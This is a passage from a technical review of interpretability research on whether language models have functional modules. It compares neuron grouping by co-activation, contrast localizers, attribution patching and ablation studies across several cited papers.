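Deng and colleagues build on this work, using the same model, and add interventions. They connect features in neighbouring layers whose activations across a prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9, discard features active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text, and treat each remaining connected piece as a candidate module. When they ablated the piece for China and amplified the one for Nigeria, a question about China's capital produced the answer "Abuja". Swapping the country this way worked 96 per cent of the time across all ten countries. Swapping the relation, for example from capital to currency, worked 93 per cent of the time.

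### Shared topic or shared computation

The main weakness of grouping by activity is that neurons with different functions may be active together because they respond to the same topic. Recipes contain food vocabulary, quantities and imperative verbs, so the neurons for all three will be active on them. Conversely, neurons for a computation used across all topics may not form a group at all. Nearly every English text requires verbs to agree with their subjects, so a neuron for agreement would have a similar average activation on all of them. Yu and colleagues' rescaling removes this constant part, leaving little by which to group the neuron.

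Individual neurons may not separate an abstract idea from its topic. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) finds that most neurons in a middle layer of Qwen3.8-27B contribute to abstract ideas, topics and languages alike, and that only the whole set of neurons involved distinguishes an idea from its topic. Some ideas occur mostly with certain topics, and sharing neurons between them helps the model predict the usual topic. Grouping neurons by shared activity would therefore tend to merge an idea with its most common topic.

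Yu and colleagues' evidence doesn't show whether the neurons in a module share a function or only respond to the same topic. Each module's neurons are most active on its own texts, but the algorithm maximises exactly that. The classifier shows that the modules distinguish coding from translation, but groups of topic-sensitive neurons would too. Yu and colleagues also made separation easier by keeping only texts that belonged to exactly one category. They report no ablations, so we don't know whether removing the mathematics module would harm performance on mathematics more than on anything else. The objection applies even more strongly to Li and colleagues' clusters, because they chose blocks of 256 tokens to find features that occur in the same document.

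The results from Deng and colleagues are better evidence of function. Their piece for "capital city" works across countries, so it can't merely represent one country as a topic. They could establish this because their prompts varied the country and the question separately. This required them to decide in advance what to look for, and they also selected the relevant pieces by hand. The method did much worse on verbs, where swapping the relation (such as past tense or antonym) worked only 23 per cent of the time. Ablating the verb pieces also reduced accuracy on country questions from 100 to 73 per cent. The method also discards frequently active features that the model needs whatever the prompt. In preliminary experiments, ablating these features made the model's output incoherent.

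The most direct comparison of activity with effect comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and scored each neuron at the last token by

a = |h · ∂log p(ŷ)/∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and p(ŷ) is the probability of the model's top prediction. The score is high only if the neuron is active and changing it would change the prediction. They took the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and clustered the resulting graph into "communities".

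A community counts as explaining a new prompt if ablating it changes the prediction substantially, but ablating nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers changes the prediction very little. One community of six neurons makes the model continue the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Most predictions change little when the model keeps only these six neurons and four others that are active on most text, and the rest of the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in their six layers are ablated.

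In a smaller run with a million prompts, Shilov and colleagues repeated the search with other scores. Communities based on activation multiplied by gradient explained 9.9 per cent of test prompts, and those based on the gradient alone explained 6.3 per cent. Communities based only on activation explained 2.5 to 2.7 per cent, slightly less than the 2.9 per cent for communities whose members had been randomly swapped. This is a serious problem for methods that use activity alone, though the comparison is somewhat harsh because the random groups still consisted of neurons selected as influential using the gradient. The test also covers only one next-word prediction, so it could miss a broad module that gradually shapes a long answer.

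Grouping neurons by effect still produces some groups that reflect topics. When a language model classified the communities, 9 per cent promoted the vocabulary of a subject such as football or abstract algebra. Far more completed common phrases (42 per cent) or suppressed particular words (20 per cent), and only 4 per cent handled retrieval and computation. Many communities have fewer than ten neurons, which is much too small to call a module for mathematics. Studies that begin with named tasks can check for shared subject matter directly, as Han and colleagues do by controlling for similarity in meaning between prompts.

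### Choosing the number of groups

Yu and colleagues set K to 5, 10, 15 and 20, but we can't use their objective to choose the best value. If all modules are the same size, B equals the number of neurons times the number of texts, divided by K². Going from 5 modules to 20 therefore cuts B to a sixteenth, whatever the model's internal structure. In the 7-billion-parameter model, ξ only roughly doubles over the same range, so fewer modules will score better on L. Classification accuracy stops improving at about K = 15, but that may depend on the seven categories the researchers chose.

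Extracting the wrong number of patterns can hide real structure. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, used independent component analysis, a method borrowed from brain imaging. The method treats the recorded activity as a sum of statistically independent signals, each with its own pattern of units, and a unit can belong to several patterns. They extracted ten patterns from one set of texts and looked for similar ones in individual new texts. Their counts add up to 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. Liu and colleagues suspect that ten patterns are too few for larger models because their functions are more finely divided. The counts are equally compatible with larger models having no stable patterns of this kind. Masking key patterns that contained under 2 per cent of the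 units badly damaged performance, which shows that those units matter but not that each pattern has a separate function.

An algorithm can choose the number of clusters by maximising Q, but researchers must still assume how much similarity to expect by chance. Lange and colleagues rarely found more than six clusters in a layer of 64 units this way, and they doubt that the usual assumption about chance similarity suits neural networks.

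Shilov and colleagues cluster at several levels of detail instead of fixing one K, then pool the results and keep the communities that pass their ablation tests. The best single level explained 5.7 per cent of prompts, six levels together explained 10.3 per cent, and adding eight more raised the total only to 10.4 per cent. Different computations evidently involve groups of different sizes, so a map with one fixed K will merge some groups and split others.

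## Finding units by contrasting two kinds of input

Researchers who already have an ability in mind can start from a localizer instead of dividing up the whole model. A localizer is the pair of stimulus sets that neuroscientists use to find the language network in a person's brain. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to language models. Matching the two sets carefully also reduces the main problem with grouping neurons by shared activity, because units that merely respond to a topic are about equally active on both sets and the comparison leaves them out.

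### Scoring a unit

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect target stimuli, which need the ability, and control stimuli, which resemble them but don't need it.
2. Run every stimulus through the model and record the activation of every unit, often at the last token.
3. Compute a t-statistic for each unit, which measures how reliably its activation differs between the two sets.
4. Keep the units with the highest values, typically the top 1 per cent, and check them on stimuli that played no part in the selection.

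The usual choice is Welch's t:

t = (x̄_T − x̄_C) / √(s_T²/n_T + s_C²/n_C)

Here x̄_T and x̄_C are the unit's average activations on the targets and controls, s_T² and s_C² are the variances, and n_T and n_C are the numbers of stimuli. Suppose a unit's activations are 2.1, 1.8, 2.4, 2.0 and 1.7 on five sentences, and 0.9, 1.3, 1.1, 0.6 and 1.1 on five strings of made-up words. The averages are 2.0 and 1.0, the variances are 0.075 and 0.07, and t is 1/√(0.015 + 0.014), or about 5.9. Another unit might average 30 on the sentences and 20 on the made-up words, with a variance of 250 in each set. The difference between its averages is ten times larger, but its t is only 10/√(50 + 50) = 1, so it ranks far below the first unit. AlKhamissi and colleagues ignore the signs of activations, so −3 counts as a stronger response than 2.

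A high t can come from a weak preference, because t also grows with the number of stimuli. Four times as many stimuli roughly double it. d′ avoids this problem by measuring the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a d′ of only 0.15 for units selected for theory of mind and 1.39 for language units, although both differences were highly significant.

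The check on new stimuli matters because models have so many units. AlKhamissi and colleagues count 131,072 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Even if the two sets of stimuli were interchangeable, about 6,500 of those units would pass a significance test at the 5 per cent level by chance, and taking the top 1 per cent would return 1,310 units. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) selected single neurons for their response to particular concepts. In a typical model, the neurons' selectivity (d′) was about 6 on the stimuli used to select them and about 2 on new ones.

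A localizer can pass this check by a wide margin. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues contrasted grammatical with ungrammatical sentences for 67 patterns of English grammar, using 1,000 sentence pairs for each pattern. They split the pairs in half and used each half separately to select the top 1 per cent of units. Averaged over seven models, the two selections shared between 63 and 95 per cent of their units, depending on the pattern. When they assigned the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" at random to grammatical sentences, the overlap was 1 per cent, as expected by chance.

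### Pooling conditions or requiring all of them

An ability usually has several aspects, and one pair of stimulus sets may capture only one of them. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, therefore used several target and control conditions to look for theory-of-mind units. In one of their localizers, some target stories involve a false belief and others a desire, while the control stories include some about outdated photographs and some that describe people. They scored each unit in two ways:

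simple: m = t(all targets, all controls)

conjunctive: m = the lowest t(Tⱼ, Cₖ) over all pairs of a target condition Tⱼ and a control condition Cₖ

Suppose each condition has 100 stimuli. Unit A has a t of 7.5 for false-belief stories against either control, but only 0.7 for desire stories against either control. Unit B has a t of 3.2 in all four comparisons. If the spread is equal in every condition, the simple version gives A about 5.5 and B about 4.5, so A ranks higher even though it barely responds more to desire stories than to the controls. The conjunctive version gives A 0.7 and B 3.2. The conjunctive version therefore guards against selecting units that respond to only one target condition, or that respond to a peculiarity of one control, such as the absence of photographs.

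The simple version is less affected by noise because it uses all the stimuli in one test, whereas the conjunctive score depends on the weakest comparison. Tsvilodub and colleagues repeated the selection ten times, holding back a different tenth of the stimuli each time. Units from the simple version still differed significantly on the held-back stimuli in at least eight of the ten rounds, and units from the conjunctive version did so in five to seven. The two versions shared 50 per cent of their units in one localizer and 66 per cent in another, and ablating either selection had similar effects.

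Tsvilodub and colleagues also keep a unit only if its score is statistically significant, and they cap the selection at 1 per cent, so they may select fewer than that when the evidence is weak. But they rank units by the absolute value of m, which is a poor fit for the conjunctive version. Taken literally, the rule could select a unit with three high scores and one of −4, even though that unit clearly responds more strongly to a control condition than to a target.

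### The language network

AlKhamissi and colleagues used language stimuli from brain imaging studies, with 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words. They recorded the residual stream after each layer (transformer block), so their units are entries of that stream, not neurons. They analysed 18 models and used ten of them, with up to 13 billion parameters, for the language experiments.

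They set the most selective units to zero and measured each model's average score on three benchmarks. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, and GLUE tests broader language understanding. As a comparison, they ablated equally many units chosen at random from the rest of the model, and repeated this three times. The intact models scored 73.3 on average. After ablation, the averages over the ten models were:

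| Share of units ablated | Language-selective units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.25% | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

On BLiMP, where guessing scores 50, ablating the top 1 per cent of units lowered the average from 82.7 to 58.7. The models also stopped writing sensible text. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool", but it finished the sentence normally when random units were ablated instead. The effect varied a good deal between models. Llama-2-13B fell from 75.8 to 36.9, and GPT-2 XL only from 71.0 to 58.0.

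The selected units also responded somewhat like the brain's language network. They were most active on new sentences, less active on scrambled sentences and on grammatical nonsense, and least active on scrambled made-up words. They responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences. Small sets of them predicted recordings from people's language networks better than random units did, but the advantage was no longer significant with 1 per cent of the units.

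The ablations show that the models need these units, but not that the units are specific to language. Every task reaches a language model as text, so a model that can no longer process text will fail at arithmetic too. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that ablating the language units prevents a model from performing any task posed in words. In people, by contrast, damage confined to the language areas can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact.

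*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that setting units to zero is a destructive test and suggests that the localizer may have found outliers. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and zeroing them can damage a model whatever their function. Large activations alone can't raise t, because multiplying a unit's activations by 20 also multiplies their spread by 20. But an outlier with a small, consistent difference between sentences and made-up words would still rank highly, and zeroing it would do more damage than zeroing an ordinary unit. Random units with similarly large activations would have been a fairer comparison.

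### Weaker results for reasoning and theory of mind

For reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted 100 hard sums, using numbers from 100 to 200, with 100 easy ones, using numbers up to 20. They then tested the models on MATH, a set of 4,914 mathematics questions with four answer options each. For theory of mind, they contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or signs. The test was ToMi, a set of 620 short stories with questions about where a character thinks an object is or where it really is. These are the average scores of ten instruction-tuned models, with 1 per cent of units ablated:

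| Test | Intact | Selected units ablated | Random units ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| ToMi | 64.9 | 60.0 | 60.1 |

On average, the selected units were hardly more important than random ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues found signs of specialised reasoning units in three models and of specialised theory-of-mind units in four. In others, removing the selected units did less harm than removing random ones. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, scored 66.8 on ToMi without its selected units and 53.5 without random ones. Some models also did poorly to begin with, so removing units could not lower their scores much. Falcon-7B scored 24.8 on MATH, about the same as guessing.

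Larger models didn't give better results. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used the same contrasts on 11 language models and five vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They tested the language models on four text benchmarks and the vision-language models on two benchmarks with images. Ablating the selected units didn't do significantly more damage than ablating random units or the least responsive ones on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, ablating the least responsive units did significantly more damage than ablating the selected ones. Ablating units selected with the sums also did more damage on theory-of-mind tests than ablating units selected with the false-belief stories.

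### What a contrast can miss

These failures may occur because the stimuli differ in more than the ability being tested. Hard sums contain longer numbers than easy ones, so the contrast may select units that respond to three-digit numbers. The published examples also include the answers, so the model may not have to do the sums. The language contrast has a similar flaw because AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every stimulus to 12 tokens. Made-up words usually break into several tokens each, so the models probably received most of each sentence but only the first few made-up words.

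Small stimulus sets make this worse, because with ten stories per condition, a few unusual ones can determine which units rank highest. Jamaa and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets. Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 new stimuli for each condition. In one of their localizers, the target and control use the same story but different questions. For example, Ben rejects an offer of money that a computer glitch has made too small, and the question is either what Ben believes about the other player or how much money he ends up with.

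Even close matching doesn't remove every side effect. Kryvosheieva and colleagues made control pairs of grammatical sentences that differed in one noun or verb. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped by 13 per cent with the units for grammatical agreement (such as matching a verb to its subject). This is well above the 1 per cent expected by chance, but below the 15 to 23 per cent overlap between different types of agreement.

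Another possible reason is that the output of a block is the wrong place to look. It contains everything that earlier parts have written into the residual stream, so a difference there doesn't reveal which part produced it. One early computation can make the same entry differ after every later block, and setting that entry to zero also erases any other information it held. Jamaa and colleagues suggest looking inside the blocks instead. The 2025 preprint of *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* includes a search that recorded the attention and feed-forward outputs separately. Agreement mainly involved feed-forward units, while patterns that link distant words mainly involved attention units, a division that recordings of whole blocks can't show.

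The method also tests one unit at a time, so it can miss a feature spread over many units. Suppose 100 units each have a d′ of 0.2 for some ability, and their noise is independent. With 240 stimuli in each set, each unit's t is about 2.2. Even if every other unit differed only by chance, the cut-off for the top 1 per cent would be about 2.3, so a t of 2.2 would miss it. But the direction that combines all 100 units has a d′ of 2 and a t of about 22.

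A unit can respond differently to two kinds of input without affecting the model's answer. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that ablating their grammar units lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the loss ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another. They found no significant relationship between how consistently the same units were selected for a grammar pattern and how much ablating them lowered accuracy. These ablations set activations to zero. When the researchers used an average value instead, accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones, a much smaller gap.

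Wu and colleagues compared the two criteria by looking for neurons specific to Chinese or English. When they ranked neurons by estimated effect on the model's predictions, ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but the English neurons were selective in only five. When they ranked neurons by difference in activity, each language had selective neurons in seven of the nine models they tested. The choice of ranking therefore affected which language seemed to have its own neurons. Han and colleagues combine the two criteria, giving a neuron a high score only if its activation differs between two inputs and the model's answer is sensitive to that difference.

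## Finding neurons by their effect on the answer

A researcher can test whether a neuron affects an answer by changing the neuron's activation and seeing whether the answer changes. Activation patching does this with a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one detail that changes the correct answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researcher runs the model on both inputs and records the activations, then runs it on the first input again with one neuron's activation replaced by its value from the second. The researcher usually scores each run by the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", where a logit is the number a model gives each possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. If replacing the activation lowers the score, the neuron's original activation contributed to the model's preference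 for the plural verb.

Patching gives the neuron a value that it takes on similar text, so it is less likely than zeroing to damage the model for unrelated reasons. But it requires a separate run for every neuron on every pair. The model Qwen2.5-32B has about 1.8 million neurons, so testing them all on 1,000 pairs would take about 1.8 billion runs.

### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these changes together. According to *RelP* (2025), it needs only two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as each activation changes. The estimate for neuron i is

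attributionᵢ = (zᵢ on the original − zᵢ on the alternative) × ∂m/∂zᵢ

where zᵢ is the neuron's activation and m is the score. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the "keys" sentence and 0.5 on the "key" sentence, and its gradient is 0.3. Its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45, so overwriting it should lower the score by about 0.45. If either the difference in activation or the gradient is zero, the attribution is 0.

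Like a well-matched localizer, the method leaves out most neurons that only respond to a topic. It also misses neurons that the task needs but that behave the same on both inputs. For example, if two sums differ in one number, the method doesn't pick out a neuron that recognises the plus sign.

The estimate is exact only if the score changes in a straight line between the two activation values. Suppose the score rises by 1 for each unit of activation up to 1, and stays flat above that. Moving the activation from 2.0 to 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5, but the gradient at 2.0 is zero, so attribution patching misses the neuron. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the common remedy of averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In this example, the gradient is 0 for two thirds of the way and 1 for the rest, so the average is ⅓. Multiplying that by the change in activation,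 1.5, gives the correct effect of 0.5.

Attention often causes such misses. *AtP* (2024) explains that when a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change has almost no effect, even if a large change would redirect the head. The estimate can also be too high. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for the connections between components and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with estimates typically about twice the true effects.

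*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error in the estimates for the five most important components in 14 combinations of model and task. The error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the spread in true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. Most of the error came from how later layers responded. For neurons measured after their nonlinear function σ, a correction for curvature reduced the error by only 2 to 7 per cent. Zhang and Wang take this as a sign that changing these neurons has a nearly linear effect, but a small correction doesn't prove that the original error was small.

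Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching's error for a given component tends to recur across prompts for the same task, so averaging over more prompts may not remove it. They propose patching a small sample of components exactly and shifting the other estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with spending the same time checking the largest estimates. Even with this correction, attribution patching is best used to draw up a shortlist of components, which researchers can then test by intervening in the model.

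### Neurons for four kinds of task

Han and colleagues used this approach to look for functional modules in six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains:

- Language (8 tasks) covers grammar, word endings and categories, such as choosing "axis" after "that" and "axes" after "those".
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks) covers arithmetic, logic, short Python programs and simple algorithms.
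- Physical reasoning (9 tasks) includes whether an object floats or sinks and whether a stack is stable.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks) covers emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and norms. For example, Ali feels joyful after winning a competition and sad after losing it.

Most tasks have about 1,000 minimal pairs. Han and colleagues used only pairs on which the model got both answers right, and dropped a task for any model that did so on fewer than 60 per cent of pairs. Guessing would get both right on 25 per cent. They computed each neuron's attribution at the last token before the answer, summed it over all pairs, and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

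They then measured the overlap between tasks by dividing the number of neurons that two tasks share by the number that belong to either. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. For two sets of 2,000 neurons, these percentages correspond to about 457 and 117 shared neurons, while two random sets would share about two. Even tasks from different domains therefore share far more top neurons than chance would predict, but two tasks from the same domain typically share less than a quarter of them.

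To test whether the neurons matter, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and ablated them while the model did another. They overwrote the activations with those from the second task's alternative inputs, and repeated this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't. These are the figures for each domain, with losses in percentage points:

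| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within domain | Loss on other domains' tasks | Loss from ablating other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language neurons were the most selective. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B explained how heat ages a rubber band. Ablating its language neurons caused grammatical mistakes but left the physics correct. When its physical reasoning neurons were ablated instead, the explanation was grammatical but got the physics wrong.

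Social reasoning is the weakest case. Ablating one social task's neurons lowered scores on the other social tasks by only 7.9 points and on tasks in other domains by 2.0. Ablating other domains' neurons lowered scores on the social tasks by 3.7 points. Neither the 2.0-point nor the 3.7-point loss differed significantly from the 7.9-point within-domain loss (p = 0.074 and 0.146), although the corresponding differences were significant in every other domain. This is possibly because judging whether an act is moral and working out who is whose boss have less in common than two kinds of arithmetic. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, and many of them differ only in the number of terms or in whether the numbers are written as words, which probably raises that domain's average.

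All four domains have neurons in the middle and later layers, but only language has many in the early ones. The domains mostly use different neurons within the same layers, so treating each layer as one part would hide the separation.

The choice of ablation affects the size of the losses. Substituting activations from the alternative input pushes the model towards the wrong answer, which exaggerates how much it depends on the neurons. This ablation also leaves a neuron unchanged if its activation is the same on both inputs, so losses across domains could be small even if both domains need some of the same neurons. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried average activations and zeros, which avoid this second problem. The loss within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros, and the loss within social reasoning shrank from 5.6 to 1.9 and 1.5. Losses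 across domains never exceeded 1.3 points. The domains therefore remain separate under all three ablations, but the model can still solve most of the problems without these neurons.

The modules also have no clear boundary. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05 per cent of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5 per cent. Ablating the top 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. Each domain seems to have a small specialised core and to share more of its lower-ranked neurons with other domains.

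### Other explanations for the pattern

Han and colleagues chose the four domains in advance, so they checked whether the overlaps alone would produce the same groups. They had an algorithm sort the tasks into four clusters and compared these with the domains. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.78. This supports how they divided the tasks among the domains, but it doesn't show that four is the right number of groups, because they set that number themselves.

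They then ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It got both answers right on 77 per cent of the language pairs, but on only 3 per cent of the formal, 5 per cent of the physical and 9 per cent of the social ones. The three reasoning scores are below chance because it usually preferred the same answer for both inputs. Its overlaps separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but didn't separate those three from each other. The prompts alone therefore don't produce four groups in every model. But GPT-2 small is hundreds of times smaller, so the comparison can't rule out that large models simply represent the topics in more detail.

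The semantic controls test that possibility more directly. If the domains differ only in meaning, measures of similarity between the prompts should recover them as well as the neurons do. Clustering by shared vocabulary gave a Rand index of 0.12, and clustering by Qwen2.5-32B's input token vectors gave 0.04. GloVe, which represents each word by the words that tend to appear near it, gave 0.36, and SBERT, which represents whole sentences, gave 0.39. Han and colleagues also found that belonging to the same domain predicted overlap after they controlled for similarity in meaning, whichever of the four measures they used. However, the effect was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with the three cruder measures and only 0.14 with SBERT. Similarity in meaning may therefore explain much of the pattern, and a better measure of it might explain more.

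Attribution patching may also select the wrong neurons when used with some of the pairs. In three of the four logic tasks, the two inputs contain the same premises, but the question in one is which statement is right and in the other which is wrong. Attribution patching finds neurons whose activation changes between the two inputs, so it may favour neurons that respond to the wording of the question over those that perform the inference.

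Han and colleagues conclude that the organisation of language models mirrors that of the brain. They acknowledge that their assignment of tasks to brain networks is hypothetical, because many of the tasks haven't been tested against brain recordings. The comparison with the brain depends on these assignments, but the evidence that the model's neurons separate doesn't.

### How much two abilities share

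Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle found much less separation in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*. They studied ten main tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks concern the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five concern its use, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which box contains the apple. They call the first kind "formal", referring to linguistic form rather than formal reasoning.

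Instead of taking the highest-scoring neurons, they looked for a circuit that can do each task nearly alone. Its pieces are edges, the connections through which one attention head or feed-forward part affects a later one. They ranked the edges by estimated effect, using averaged gradients, and added them in order until the circuit was 85 per cent faithful. Faithfulness is

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

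where m is the intact model's score, m_∅ is its score when every edge carries activations from the alternative input, and m_C is its score when only the edges outside the circuit do. If these are 4, −4 and 2.8, then F is 6.8/8, or 0.85.

On average across the five models, the circuit for verb agreement used 0.7 per cent of the edges, and the circuit for remembering the colours of objects used 3 per cent. The median overlap was 15 per cent between two form tasks, and 11 per cent both between two use tasks and between a form task and a use task. By this measure, the models have no distinct module for the form of language. Every circuit included every feed-forward part, and most of the edges shared by all the circuits ran between these parts.

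The result changed when Hanna and colleagues tested each task's circuit on the other tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between form tasks and 0.14 between use tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 for the two kinds of pair that mixed form and use. Clustering the tasks by these scores put all the form tasks in one group. So the edges that similar tasks share contribute more to performance than the edges that dissimilar tasks share, although one task's circuit still can't recover most of the model's performance on another task.

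The different methods explain some of the disagreement with Han and colleagues. A circuit that has to reach 85 per cent faithfulness needs many weaker edges, and Han and colleagues also found that the domains became less distinct as they included weaker neurons. Hanna and colleagues count a layer's whole feed-forward part as one component, so two tasks that use different neurons in that layer appear to share it. Hanna and colleagues included no physical or social reasoning tasks, so their results aren't evidence for or against those two modules.

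### How few parts an ability depends on

Both of these studies rely on gradients. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, avoided them by switching off random groups of attention heads and recording the accuracy each time. They then searched for the individual effects that best explain the results, by minimising

(1/2M) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ · Σⱼ |xⱼ|

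Here M is the number of runs, yᵢ is the accuracy in run i, and β₀ is the accuracy with no heads off. Φᵢⱼ is 1 if head j was off in run i and 0 otherwise, and xⱼ is that head's estimated effect. The last term penalises every nonzero estimate, so only heads with clear effects keep a nonzero value. This works if few heads matter and their effects roughly add up. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and finding the best five by removing them one at a time would take 5,120 evaluations, while the random method took 100 or 200.

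Bair and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Zeroing the five heads found for mathematics lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by 40.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 60.5 in Qwen2.5-7B, while scores on four general benchmarks fell by about one point. For writing code, the loss ranged from 6.9 to 49.0 points across models. They say that larger models localise abilities more strongly, but their Qwen results don't support this, since the loss on GSM8K was 31.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 60.5 at 7 billion and 23.3 at 14 billion.

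Two heads account for 35 points of the loss on GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier research on arithmetic found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. They may therefore fetch the numbers, while the calculation happens elsewhere. In preliminary experiments by Bair and colleagues, models that kept the task-specific heads but lost most of the others did poorly, which is consistent with this explanation.

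The search also found heads that many abilities depend on. Removing one head from the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general benchmarks. Bair and colleagues excluded such heads before measuring how selective the rest were, which makes the separation between abilities look cleaner than it is. The list of heads is also uncertain. With 100 runs, the method recovered on average only a third of the top five heads found by removing each head individually. With 300 runs, it recovered about half.

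Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether a small set of neurons can be both sufficient and necessary for a task. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons (counting the same neuron at two tokens as two) were almost sufficient for verb agreement when every other feed-forward neuron was held at its average activation. Holding only those 200 at their averages removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

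Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from units in the feed-forward part's output. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because σ acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons, whereas the output mixes the neurons together. This may explain why Hanna and colleagues found circuits that took up a large share of the model when they repeated their analysis with what they call neurons. They used that term for units in the outputs of heads and feed-forward parts.

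Arora and colleagues also replaced averaged gradients with the method from *RelP*, which treats each nonlinear step as linear during the backward pass, for instance by holding the attention weights fixed. With this change, circuits built from neurons were as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Neurons may still have several meanings because of superposition, but that didn't prevent a compact description of this task.

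They then traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 influential neurons, they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Weakening the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state. This comes much closer to explaining a computation than finding a module does, but it covers only one narrow kind of question. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

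The four studies agree that a narrow task depends heavily on a small fraction of the model. They measured this in different ways:

| Study | Parts examined | Parts selected | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Neurons at the last token | Top 0.1% | Ablate them during another task |
| Hanna and colleagues | Edges between components | Enough for 85% faithfulness | Keep them and overwrite the rest |
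| Bair and colleagues | Attention heads | Five | Set them to zero |
| Arora and colleagues | Neurons at every token | About 200 | Keep only them, then remove only them |

Only Han and colleagues provide evidence that broad kinds of reasoning have separate neurons. They examined feed-forward neurons at one token, so they could not have found the attention heads that retrieve numbers from earlier in a sum. Nobody has yet shown that the neurons they found belong to the same modules as these heads.

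### Abilities and formats

Tasks that need the same ability often have the same format, so a search for neurons that support the ability can find neurons that respond to the format instead. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks that Han and colleagues used share a template of two solved examples followed by a new case, and three of the nine social tasks use a similar one. The shared format could raise the overlap among the physical tasks and between the physical and social tasks. The semantic controls compare what prompts mean, so they may not fully account for this effect.

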